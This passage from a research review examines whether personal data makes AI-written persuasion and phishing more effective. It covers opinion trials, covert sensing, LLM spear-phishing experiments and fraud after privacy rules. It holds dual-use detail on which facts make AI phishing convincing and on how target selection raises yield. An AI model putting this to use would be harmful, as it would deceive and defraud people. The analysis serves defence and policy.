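In a second study, Meguellati and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 create advertisements without any information about the 800 participants. The advertisements used general principles such as expert authority and popularity, and 59.1% of participants preferred them to human-made ones. The advantage was largest for appeals to authority, at 63.0%, and disappeared for claims that the offer was about to run out. This study used newer models and different images, so it is not directly comparable with the first, but it is another example of models doing well without knowing anything about their audience.

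### Signals that people do not choose to send

The smallest trial found the largest effect of personal data. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with GPT-4 Turbo about opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the model received the participant's heart rate and pupil size after every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the use of these signals only after their second conversation. An assistant could obtain such signals only if its tool permissions covered the sensors.

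While the sensing was secret, participants rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position with sensing than without it, on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants shifted towards the model in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without.

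The signals may not have caused these large differences. Conversations without sensing lacked both the signals and the instructions to adapt. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in 99.6% of comparisons when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the signals. So the signals changed what the model wrote, but Wei and colleagues did not test whether the instructions alone would have persuaded people as well. The model also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, with question marks in 68% of its replies compared with 92% without them. If a more assertive style explains the effect, an operator could ask the model for that style without using sensors.

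### Why the results differ

The trials vary in much more than whether the model had data.

| Trial | Models | Data about the person | Outcome | Contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 19, up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 | Opinion, reasons, demographics, politics | Agreement, 0 to 100 | About 9 minutes |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Six demographic and political facts | Agreement, 1 to 5 | One short debate |
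| *Can AI Change Your View?* | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | Five traits inferred from posts | Public award for a changed view | Forum replies |
| Caffier and colleagues | GPT-4.5 | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Share of a ten-cent bonus | Short posts |
| Meguellati and colleagues, first study | GPT-3.5 | One personality trait | Ratings of a product | A one-line advertisement |
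| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Heart rate and pupil size | Rated persuasiveness, agreement | 6 to 8 minutes per conversation |

Studies of whether personal data helps models change political opinions appear to conflict mostly because they use different baselines. When researchers compare a personalised model with the same model without the data, the gains in persuasion are small or too uncertain to support a conclusion.

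The type of data probably explains some of the rest. Personalisation can only work if people respond differently to the same argument, and Salvi and colleagues note that scholars disagree about how much responses vary. Demographic facts may be poor predictors of which argument will persuade someone. Heart rate could be more useful because it changes during the conversation and may show how the person reacted to the latest argument.

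The effect of targeting can also depend on the issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites earlier work in which all kinds of messages moved opinions on a universal basic income, but opinions on an immigration policy shifted clearly only when the messages were targeted.

People can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overstate real influence. One participant in Wei and colleagues' study found the model's points quite valid but kept the same opinion. Some of the more favourable evidence for personalisation relies partly on ratings. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles did better than generic ones, both on rated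 persuasiveness and on willingness to pay or donate. Clicking a link in a phishing email takes less thought than giving up a political opinion, so personal data could matter more in phishing than in political persuasion.

The effect of longer contact is the hardest to judge, because most trials last minutes. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed 992 people through five daily conversations with an AI about their relationships. One group used a model with no personal information, another used a model with summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third used a model with a profile from a survey of their personality, life events and habits. Repeated use was the main reason people's views of the AI's competence and usefulness changed, along with how close they felt to it. Personalisation affected how they sought advice and shared information, but the researchers didn't measure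 whether the models could change anyone's opinions.

Velez and colleagues tested longer contact but did not vary how much personal data the assistant had. They built an assistant that ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. Participants who already used AI could import a profile from their usual assistant. For the next eight weeks, the assistant covertly argued against one group's views on a universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally. That group's opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). A single open attempt at persuasion moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

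The covert assistant had weeks to become familiar with its users and a ready-made profile of many of them, but it shifted opinions about a tenth as much as one direct conversation did. This was partly because 40% of its users never encountered the argument. Opinions among those who did shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations. However, the assistant was instructed not to arouse suspicion and could mention the policy at most once per session, whereas an agent trying to get Carol's savings could pursue that goal in every conversation.

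### Newer models

Experiments on whether models change opinions more with personal data than without it have mostly used models from 2023 to early 2025. Velez and colleagues used newer models but gave every group the same access to data. Akbulut and colleagues varied the data and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to summarise the survey answers, but studied advice and disclosure rather than opinion change. Neither trial shows how much personal data helps a 2026 model to change someone's mind.

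Better models won't necessarily gain more from personal data. They may be better at inferring what matters to a person from a few facts, which would raise *p*₁, but they also argue better without any facts about the person, which raises *p*₀. In a separate experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions on a universal basic income by 0.815 standard deviations, and one with DeepSeek V3.2 moved them by 0.560. As *p*₁ and *p*₀ both rise, the gap between them could widen or narrow.

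### What these trials cannot show

All of these trials measure effects on people whom the researchers recruited or happened to find. A manipulative agent can choose its targets, and personal data may help it more in choosing them than in wording its messages. Suppose that, in a group of 1,000 people, 50 each have a 40% chance of falling for a certain fraud and the other 950 each have a 1% chance. An agent that writes to 100 of them at random can expect about 3 victims. If it sends the same message to a list of 100 that includes all 50 susceptible people, it can expect about 20. A trial that varied only the wording would not detect this benefit from personal data.

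If messages cost nothing, the agent could instead write to all thousand people and expect about 30 victims, but someone would be more likely to report it. The benefit of selecting targets therefore depends on how quickly banks, email providers and the police react to reports, which opinion trials don't measure.

The trials also provide little evidence about relationships that last for months. An agent could learn which appeals work on one person and wait for a bad week to use them. Its memory could therefore matter much more than it does over five days of advice.

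Most of the personal data in these experiments describes what sort of person someone is, and much less of it describes what could hurt them. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that most studies tailor messages to opinions or demographics, although assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT now store memories about their users. Knowing someone's age and how they vote is different from knowing that they are ashamed of a late tax payment. The survey in Akbulut and colleagues' trial came closest to such knowledge, but after the model heightened the emotional content of conversations in a pilot, they changed its instructions to stop this. Wei and colleagues kept to everyday opinions and avoided personal decisions about health, money or safety. These choices were ethically sound, but they exclude the cases in which personal data might help a manipulator most.

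Finally, most of these researchers did not record how the models changed people's minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for not tracking how often models use manipulative techniques or whether those techniques change beliefs and behaviour. A profile that makes an argument full of facts only 0.43 points more persuasive might add much more to an appeal to grief or shame.

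## Experiments on personalised phishing

A phishing message contains a lie about who sent it or what its link is for, so phishing experiments come closer to manipulation than trials of political argument do. Researchers also observe what people do, by sending harmless imitations to staff or volunteers and measuring the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link. Some messages are generic, and others are spear phishing, written for one recipient.

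In most of these experiments, personal data raised the click rate, by a larger proportion than it raised opinion change. But the best-known figures for this increase are too high because they come from comparing messages that differ in more than their use of personal data.

### Messages to 7,741 university employees

The largest experiment took place at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of its regular security training. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, started with only employees' email addresses. Web searches found public information about 4,010 of the 7,741 employees (51.8%). Small open models on the researchers' own hardware summarised this information and wrote personalised messages, usually about a conference, a seminar or a collaboration. Each message cost about $0.03.

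Employees clicked on 3.9% of generic messages, 10.0% of messages that models personalised, and 24.2% of messages that a security researcher personalised by hand. The researcher used the same information as the models and spent seven minutes on each of 100 messages.

Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation by models almost triples the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of them work, gives the increase as 2.4 times. Both figures overstate how much using personal data raised the click rate. Most of the people who received generic messages had no public information available about them. These people clicked on generic messages less often than people with public information did, perhaps because more of their accounts were unused.

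The researchers had anticipated this problem and sent generic messages to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Of those whose message arrived, 5.9% clicked, compared with 10.4% of similar people who received a model's personalised message. (The published rate for personalised messages is 10.0% because it includes messages that never arrived.) In this fairer comparison, personalisation multiplied the click rate by 1.8, an increase of 4.5 percentage points (95% interval roughly 2.3 to 6.8).

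Even this gap may not be due to the data alone. One generic message was a password notice much like those in the university's earlier training, and the other was an invitation to a survey. An invitation to a conference may attract more academics than either, whether or not it mentions their research. To separate the effect of the personal details from that of the type of message, the researchers would have needed to send the same invitations without those details.

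BIFOLD argues that real click rates are probably higher, because the employees had received training, knew that a phishing exercise was coming, and faced only simple models. This is plausible, but it is less clear that the gap between personalised and generic messages would also be larger, since a warning could reduce clicks on both.

### How much information the models needed

Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three similar-sized groups by the length of the profile a model had written about each person. Their counts can be used to compare personalised and generic messages within each group.

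| Length of profile | Generic messages | Model-personalised messages | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 5.5% | 12.7% | 7.2 |
| Medium | 6.6% | 12.1% | 5.4 |
| Long | 5.5% | 6.3% | 0.9 |
| All with public information | 5.9% | 10.4% | 4.5 |
| No public information | 3.6% | None sent | – |

People with short or medium profiles clicked on personalised messages about twice as often as people with long ones. In the long-profile group, the click rate was only 0.9 points higher with personalisation, a difference that could easily be chance.

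The researchers suggest that models given only a few facts built their messages around them, while models given long profiles tended to paraphrase, drift off the subject and lose the details that made the messages personal. Their measurements support this only weakly. Messages to the long-profile group repeated a median of 17% of the profile's words, compared with 18% in the other groups. About 70% of them had very little overlap in subject with the profile, compared with 62% to 65% in the other groups.

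Another possible explanation is that people with long profiles are senior academics who receive so many conference invitations that they ignore them. They were no more cautious about generic messages, but those messages weren't invitations. Long profiles might also be less accurate, because the models sometimes blended people with similar names, which would make a profile longer.

The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that trimming a long profile would protect anyone. If the researchers' explanation is right, trimming could even help an attacker by leaving the model with a few clear facts. But they compared different people rather than removing information from anyone's profile, so this is a guess. The people protected in the experiment were those whose email address turned up nothing in a search.

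Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, also found that phishing messages can be personalised with little information. They collected posts from 200 public Instagram profiles and had five models write 17,916 messages from them, but did not send any. New posts added little information after the first ten, and the researchers estimate that 10 to 15 posts are enough to personalise a message. The average profile contained eight or nine distinct names, places and similar items, but only one or two of these appeared in the message. The models added many other such items, most of which were invented.

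A rule that removed nine-tenths of someone's posts might therefore leave enough for a personalised message. Carol Dembski's entry on her school's staff page, with her name and job title, contains as many true facts as most of those messages used.

### What removing public traces would achieve

The Braunschweig figures allow a rough estimate of how much the removal of public traces would reduce clicks across a whole organisation. Suppose that an attacker writes to every employee, personalising the message whenever a search finds something and sending a generic one otherwise. The expected click rate is

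0.518 × 10.39% + 0.482 × 3.61% = 7.12%.

Now suppose that half of the people with public traces remove them completely. They will receive generic messages instead, and will presumably click on these as often as the people with traces in the experiment did, at 5.85%. The click rate becomes

0.259 × 10.39% + 0.259 × 5.85% + 0.482 × 3.61% = 5.95%.

Clicks fall by about a sixth, from 71 to 59 per thousand employees. If everyone removed their traces, clicks would fall by a third, to about 48 per thousand. Most clicks would remain because many people also click on generic messages.

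The estimate depends on several assumptions, most of them favourable to data minimisation:

- The whole gap between generic and personalised messages comes from the data, and none of it from the more attractive subject.
- Removal leaves nothing that a search on the email address can find.
- The attacker has no other source. If a broker or an old breach supplied an equally good substitute for half of the missing profiles, the fall would shrink from 1.2 points to 0.6.
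- The people who remove their traces are typical of those who have them.

The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If only the third of people with the longest profiles removed their traces, the overall click rate would fall by about 0.15 points. If only the third with the shortest profiles did so, it would fall by about 1.2 points, as much as if a random half of everyone with traces removed them. These figures are uncertain, because only about 180 people in each group received a generic message. Still, people with short profiles may benefit most from removing their traces, although they are probably the least likely to see those traces as a problem.

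Removing traces could become more valuable as models improve. If a model matched the security researcher's 24.2% success rate with personalised messages, the click rate for the whole organisation would be 14.3%. Removing half of the traces would then cut that rate by a third, to 9.5%. Czybik and colleagues treat the researcher's result as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but models in late 2026 may be able to outperform a person who spends seven minutes on each message.

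Few organisations could remove all the personal details they publish. Czybik and colleagues note that universities and public bodies have to publish names, roles and contact details so that people can reach their staff. They recommend leaving out unnecessary personal details and making the rest harder to link to an email address. But they put technical protection first, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, because some people will always click on phishing links.

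### How a weak control exaggerates the effect of data

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) obtained much more dramatic figures in a smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people around universities and divided them into four groups of about 25. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, reported the same results in 2026.

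| Message | Click rate |
| --- | --- |
| Control, adapted from old spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by models | 54% |
| Researched and written by models, with human corrections | 56% |

The experiment doesn't show how much of the rise in click rate from 12% to 54% was due to personal data. The control message began as ordinary spam from the researchers' own inboxes, which they toned down until email programs accepted it. The models' messages included facts about the recipient, but they also had better writing, a more plausible sender and a more attractive offer. Any of these differences could have raised the click rate.

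The experts' message relied on a single fact about its recipients, that they studied or worked at universities. Everyone in that group received the same email, which invited students of all subjects to apply for work as research assistants. It attracted as many clicks as messages based on an individual profile of each person.

This result is also fragile, because with about 25 people per group the experiment could have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. A formatting error also expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert messages, and 72% of the people who received those clicked. The click rate for the other 13 was about 38%, which would put the individual profiles ahead again.

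The participants were also unusually easy to research and to persuade. They had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in which field. This helped the models find the right person, so the reported accuracy of the profiles, 88%, is probably higher than an attacker would achieve from a name alone. (Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described somebody else.)

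Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, mainly because it saves time. Researching and writing one message by hand took them about 34 minutes, while the models did both for roughly four cents. Data minimisation would reduce this advantage only if it made the search for information about the target slower or less successful. It would not reduce the saving on generic messages, which models also write almost for free.

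Two student theses also found that personalised messages beat generic ones, but neither had a comparable control group. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, from Utrecht University, tested personalised messages on employees of a professional services firm and compared the results with those of earlier generic campaigns. In *Artificial Scams*, Maroni (2026) recorded clicks from 8 of 28 people who received personalised messages and 1 of 28 who were on the list for a generic one. The first group had volunteered through an online form, while the second came from a university mailing list and was sent its messages three weeks later.

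### Details that convince and details that give the fraud away

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied the facts in messages shown to the same people to find out which facts made the messages more convincing. The participants, 180 working adults in the United States, supplied facts about their own jobs. GPT-4o used these to write eight messages for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants knew that the messages were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

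| Facts available to the model | Convincingness | Would open the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

On average, each extra level raised convincingness by 2.40 points (95% interval 1.29 to 3.51) and the odds of choosing to open the link by 28% (13% to 46%). Most of the persuasion required no fact beyond the employer's name, since nearly a third of people would have opened the link at the lowest level. Every level included at least one fact, so the experiment doesn't show how much the employer's name itself contributed.

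Messages that mentioned a coworker showed the clearest gain. In 300 of the 358 messages at the highest level, a named sender mentioned the participant's coworker, and participants would have opened the link in 47.3% of these. The published figures imply a rate of about 21% for the other 58, which is lower than at any other level. GPT-4o decided which messages mentioned the coworker, so the two sets may differ in other ways. But the pattern suggests that one fact about a relationship can do more to persuade someone to open a link than several facts about their job. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite older work in which information from people's social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%.

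Personal detail also made people less likely to report a message. Participants would have reported about 25% of the messages with the least personal detail and about 16% of those with the most. By using personal detail, a manipulative agent that contacts thousands of people gains more victims and has longer before somebody blocks it.

Wrong details had the opposite effect. One participant noticed that a message mentioned lesson plans, which were not part of the job, and another noticed that the sender's team did not exist. Of 329 comments about personalisation, 109 described it as a reason for suspicion, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. In Maroni's experiment, 8 of the 23 people addressed by the correct name clicked, but none of the five addressed by the wrong name did. Seven of 14 people clicked when the topic matched their interests, compared with 1 of 14 when it didn't. These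 samples are very small, but the results agree with what Francia and colleagues' participants wrote.

Like the mismatched donation appeals, these results suggest that outdated records can protect people. But an attacker who has a fact or two that are certain to be true can avoid the risk of using outdated details by relying only on those facts.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues showed 70 people either messages that models had written from Instagram posts or real phishing emails from an industry database. On a five-point scale of suspicion, participants rated the models' messages 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. Genuine business emails scored 3.11, slightly more suspicious than the models' messages. But the participants were strangers to the people in the posts, so they could judge only whether a message looked personal, and a wrong name or an invented hobby would not have put them off.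 The study also can't separate the effect of the posts from that of better writing, because participants saw no model-written messages without personal data.

### Why deception gains more from data than argument does

In the largest trial of political persuasion, personal data added only 0.43 points to an opinion change of about nine points. In the Braunschweig phishing experiment, it nearly doubled clicks among comparable people. Opinion change and clicks are too different to compare exactly, and no experiment has tested both with the same people and data. Still, there is good reason to expect personal data to help phishing more than political persuasion.

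A fact about the recipient is rarely evidence for a political claim. If a model argues to Carol that a tax would reduce poverty, the fact that she is 63 and keeps a school's accounts may help it choose an example, but doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. The model's best material is information about taxes, which no privacy rule removes. In a conversation, Carol will also tell it her objections.

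The recipient of an email must instead judge whether the sender is who they claim to be. Here a fact about her does count as evidence, because people who know her are more likely to have it than strangers are. She often decides within a few seconds, before the sender can learn anything from a reply.

Suppose that Carol gets an unexpected message that mentions a project she is working on. Before considering that detail, she thinks the message has a 20% chance of being genuine. If 80% of genuine senders would mention the project but only 10% of fraudsters could, her estimate should rise to 67%. If the message instead contained a mistake that 1% of genuine senders and 10% of fraudsters would make, her estimate should fall from 20% to about 2%. (These figures are invented.) This would explain why one wrong name can ruin an otherwise well-informed message.

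In the same example, if personalisation costs three cents and 60% of fraudsters can mention the project, genuine senders are barely more likely than fraudsters to mention it, and Carol's estimate should rise only to 25%. A rational reader would stop trusting such details once they became easy to find. People probably adjust slowly, and until they do, attackers can exploit a habit of trust that used to serve people well. Data minimisation helps in a way that training can't, because it keeps some facts hard enough to find that they remain useful as proof of identity.

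Personal data can make a phishing message relevant as well as making the sender's identity convincing. Most of the Braunschweig messages claimed to come from invented outsiders, such as conference organisers, who would not be expected to know much about the recipient. These messages mainly used the data to offer recipients something that suited their work. Making a message relevant may take much less data than faking an identity. Heiding and colleagues' experts made theirs relevant to a whole group with one fact, and the Utrecht thesis found that messages tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than messages tailored to the individual.

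Carol can't stop a fraudster from learning that schools have accounts to settle, or withhold what other widows' purchases reveal about her. A rule restricting data is more likely to protect the facts that would make a false identity believable, such as her last pharmacy order or the date of her meeting with the lawyer. These experiments tested public information and facts that participants supplied. None gave a model purchased or stolen records, or access to the recipient's inbox, so they may understate what more private data would add.

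### What clicks do not measure

A click is only the first step in a fraud. In all of the field experiments, the link led to a harmless page and nobody lost money. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a real phishing link leads to a loss, and instead borrowed rates of 0.6% to 7.9% from ordinary online marketing. If those rates applied in Braunschweig, the 4.5-point gain from personalisation would mean between 0.3 and 3.6 extra victims per thousand people with public traces. This range is too wide to translate a small reduction in clicks into money saved.

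Even where personalised messages get more clicks, it is also unclear whether the people who click on them are as likely to become victims as those who click on other messages. Somebody who follows a link to a conference may still stop when the page asks for a password. In Francia and colleagues' study, 123 of the 161 comments participants made about the requested action gave it as a reason for suspicion. Unusually, the Utrecht thesis counted completed actions, and it found no advantage for the most personal messages on that measure.

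The Braunschweig researchers exempted their own server from the university's spam filter, so their click rates don't account for filtering. In a separate test, the filter stopped only one of 3,949 messages. Language models may do much better. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 messages that models had written for participants and none of 18 legitimate emails. If filters of that quality were widely used, they could prevent far more clicks than removing public traces, and they would also protect people who have no traces to remove.

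The experiments also don't show what happens when an agent continues after its first message. Three of the 28 people who received Maroni's personalised messages replied, and two of them pointed out mistakes, one about a name and one about an interest. The person addressed by the wrong name apparently thought the sender had contacted them by mistake. A manipulative agent could use such replies to correct its profile of the person before writing again.

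## Fraud after tracking limits, privacy repeals and data breaches

Phishing experiments only measure clicks, so they can't show whether restricting data saves anyone money. Natural experiments, in which a law, a company's decision or an accident changes the data available about some people and not others, come closer. Researchers compare what happens to the two groups. The comparison measures the whole product in the formula above, (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *r* × (1 − *s*), without separating its terms. It also accounts for substitution, because real criminals have had time to look for other data.

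The two groups usually differ from the start, so researchers compare how much each one changes, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose a privacy rule covers everyone in one town and nobody in another. After the rule, monthly fraud complaints rise from 50 to 55 in the first town (10%) and from 60 to 72 in the second (20%). If complaints in the first town would also have risen by 20% without the rule, they would have reached 60, so the rule prevented 5 complaints a month, or about 8%. The method gives the wrong answer if complaints in the two towns would have grown at different rates anyway.

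### Apple's tracking rule

On 26 April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before using the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies combine records about one person from different apps and websites. By March 2022, 17% of users had agreed. Apps could still record what people did inside them, but companies found it much harder to link those records. The rule did not apply to Android phones.

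*Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, a working paper by Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023, revised August 2025), tested whether the rule reduced fraud. They used location data on visits to shops and banks to estimate the share of smartphone users in each US zip code who had iPhones before the rule. The average was 46%. They then compared monthly complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance, across zip codes within the same county from January 2019 to June 2022.

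After the rule, a zip code with a 10-point higher iPhone share had 6.1% fewer complaints per resident than if it had followed the trend elsewhere in the county. Zip codes with many and few iPhones had followed similar trends before the rule. The gap opened within two months and kept growing. Complaints could respond this quickly because criminals can sell and use stolen data within hours, and victims often notice soon. In a 2021 US survey that Bian and colleagues cite, 44% of identity theft victims discovered the theft within a day and another 33% within a month.

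The digital rights group EFF welcomed an early draft of the study, which used location tracking data to measure the benefits of less tracking. However, EFF objected to the source of the data, SafeGraph, a company it accuses of collecting personal data unethically.

### How large the effect is

Bian and colleagues also used complaint records from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency. These records cover many more kinds of fraud than the finance regulator's, and they show smaller effects.

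| Complaints | Change for a 10-point higher iPhone share |
| --- | --- |
| Finance regulator, published | −6.1% |
| Finance regulator, including unpublished | −5.6% |
| FTC identity theft database | −2.5% |
| All consumer complaints collected by the FTC | −1.1% |
| Those reporting any financial loss | −1.1% |
| Those reporting a loss of at least $1,000 | −1.8% |

The top figure is the best known, but the last two are more relevant to manipulation because they count people who lost money. About half of the finance regulator's complaints concern the three big credit bureaus, often because a credit report contains wrong information. Some of these errors come from fraudsters who borrowed in the victim's name, and others are clerical. Excluding complaints about the credit bureaus gives a similar result, so those complaints alone don't explain it.

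The 6.1% estimate also looks too large. If the same relationship held down to a zip code with no iPhones, Apple's rule would have removed about a quarter of the complaints in an average zip code, which is a lot for one phone setting. The estimate for all consumer complaints implies a more believable 5% reduction.

Part of the difference may arise because iPhone buyers tend to be richer and better educated. When Bian and colleagues controlled for age, gender, education, income and unemployment, the estimate shrank by up to half. They argue that these controls also remove some of the real effect. They ruled out pandemic relief fraud more convincingly, because complaints did not diverge in the same way after either of the two main rounds of relief payments.

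The estimate has also changed greatly between versions of the paper. Bian and colleagues put the fall at 2.63% in a June 2023 draft and at 13.3% in a July 2024 draft. All three versions show a fall, but an estimate that changes this much as researchers refine their data and methods is weak evidence of how large the fall was.

### What the rule saved

Bian and colleagues estimate that the rule prevented about $274 million a year in fraud losses. They start from the 1.1% fall in complaints that report a loss, multiply by five because about half of US smartphones are iPhones, multiply by the 83% of users who refused tracking, and apply the result to the $6 billion that consumers reported losing in 2021:

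0.011 × 5 × 0.83 × $6 billion ≈ $274 million.

This is about 4.6% of the losses reported that year. Consumers reported losing $12.5 billion in 2024. If the rule prevented losses in the same proportion that year, it saved about $570 million.

Multiplying by 83% seems to be a mistake. The 1.1% already reflects what happened in places where 17% of iPhone users allowed tracking, so the calculation adjusts for them twice. Without that step, the saving in 2021 would be $330 million.

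Statistical uncertainty matters more, because the estimated 1.1% fall in complaints with a loss is significant only at the 10% level. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 2.3% to a rise of about 0.2%, which by the same calculation gives a range from nearly $600 million saved to about $40 million lost. But people never report most fraud to the FTC, and large losses seem to have fallen more than small ones, so the true saving could be well above the central estimate.

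Reported fraud losses kept rising after Apple introduced the rule. Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to the FTC, more than twice as much as in the year the rule took effect. Fraud would presumably have grown slightly faster without it.

### Whether less data explains the fall

If the rule worked by making data scarce, it should have reduced complaints about frauds that need personal data and left other complaints unchanged. Bian and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Complaints about credit reports fell by 5.5% and complaints about debt collection by 5.7%, while complaints about student loans barely changed. Complaints about mortgages fell by an estimated 2.8%, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from those for either group.

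They also searched the text of the FTC's complaints for words such as "identity", "unauthorized" and "data breach". Identity theft complaints that contained one of these words fell by 7.2%, and the rest did not fall. The list also included "incorrect" and "wrong", so the search picked up some complaints unrelated to stolen data.

The evidence from companies is harder to interpret. After the rule, companies with an app became less likely to suffer a cyber incident in a given month than companies without one. The gap was 4.9 percentage points, about half the average rate of 9.7%. Breaches and misuse of data accounted for nearly all of the gap. But the rule didn't make companies delete the data they already held, so it is unclear why it would halve their incidents. Companies with apps may have improved their security at the same time. Some of the incidents were privacy violations, which the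 rule might have reduced directly by stopping the tracking that people complained about.

Bian and colleagues counted posts on 38 dark-web forums, where criminals trade advice and stolen goods anonymously. Posts about Apple devices fell by about 34% relative to posts about drugs, weapons and human trafficking. Posts about identity theft, data breaches and similar topics fell by about 22%, and posts about malicious software hardly changed. Bian and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

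They also compared dark-web price lists from 2020 and 2023. Data that probably came from people's phones became about 60% more expensive relative to other listings, and so did financial information. If criminals had found equally good and cheap substitutes, the price should not have risen much. But two price lists three years apart can't show whether prices rose when the rule took effect or for some other reason in between.

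### The repeal of the broadband privacy rules

A second natural experiment went in the opposite direction. In 2016, the US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules that would have required internet providers to get customers' consent before using or sharing sensitive data, such as browsing history and precise location. Congress repealed the rules in March 2017, before they took effect, and barred the agency from adopting similar ones.

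Bian and colleagues measured how much data each large provider collected and how many data-sharing tools from other companies it built into its apps, then compared areas served by different providers. After the repeal, complaints rose faster where providers collected or shared more data, and there was no sign of this pattern before the repeal. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's exposure to such providers was associated with 3.9% to 6.1% more complaints, depending on the measure and the comparison.

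This result makes it less likely that some peculiarity of iPhone owners explains the first one, but it has its own weaknesses. The rules had never taken effect, so the repeal changed only what providers expected regulators to do. The researchers argue that providers had been holding back since 2015 because they expected the rules, but the researchers did not observe this. They also measured data collection using privacy labels that Apple introduced in December 2020, so they had to assume that the providers that collected the most data then had also collected the most in 2017.

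### Displacement and substitution

Criminals may have responded to Apple's rule by targeting Android users instead. This would seriously distort a difference-in-differences estimate, which would count a fraud that moved from an iPhone owner to an Android owner as a fall in one group and a rise in the other, even though the total stayed the same. Bian and colleagues argue that displacement within zip codes would have made the effect largest where there were many Android users to target, but it was largest where most people had iPhones. They concede that they can't rule out displacement altogether.

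The comparison could instead understate the benefit of limiting tracking, because tracking fewer iPhone users might have made Android users slightly harder to profile too. The economic models suggest that this effect is small.

The main results end in June 2022, before ChatGPT and well before capable AI agents. The effect grew when Bian and colleagues extended the data to the end of 2024, so criminals apparently hadn't yet found a good replacement for tracking data. But an agent that can assemble a profile from staff pages, obituaries and old posts may not need a phone's advertising identifier to learn that Carol Dembski is a widow who owns her house. A tracking limit could then protect people less in 2026 than it did in 2022, but the complaint records can't yet show whether it does.

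### Fraud without manipulation

Many victims of identity theft never speak to the thief. Someone who has Carol's Social Security number and date of birth can open a credit card in her name. The thief deceives a bank employee, or nobody if the bank approves applications automatically, and Carol finds out when a debt collector writes to her. Data minimisation may prevent this crime, but that doesn't count as protecting Carol from manipulation, because nobody manipulated her.

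Apple's rule had its clearest effect on complaints of this kind. Imposter scams, in which a criminal pretends to be a bank, a company or an official, are much closer to what a manipulative agent would do, but Bian and colleagues don't report a separate result for them. The 1.1% fall in complaints with a financial loss includes imposter scams along with many other frauds, so it is a better guide than the 6.1% figure, though still a rough one.

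Fraud records also leave out manipulation that is legal or that the victim never notices. If a sales agent uses Carol's loneliness to sell her an expensive annuity, she may be pleased with it for years. A privacy rule that prevented the sale would not change the number of complaints.

### Laws that require companies to report breaches

Breach notification laws require an organisation that has lost personal data to tell the people concerned and, in many states, a regulator. California's law came first, in 2003, and all fifty US states had one by 2018. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the states' different adoption dates as a natural experiment. They found that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by 6.1% between 2002 and 2009. (The match with the figure for Apple's rule is a coincidence.) They say that up to 35% of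 known identity thefts begin with a corporate breach, so the laws would have prevented at most about 2% of all identity theft.

In an earlier draft, which gave the figure as 5.7%, Romanosky and colleagues describe two ways the laws could work. People who receive a letter can freeze their credit or close an account, and companies that want to avoid sending letters have a reason to protect data better. The second effect is closer to data minimisation, because a company can also avoid the letters by holding less data. The laws' effect is hard to measure, since 56% of identity theft victims in one survey cited in the draft did not know how the thief had got their data.

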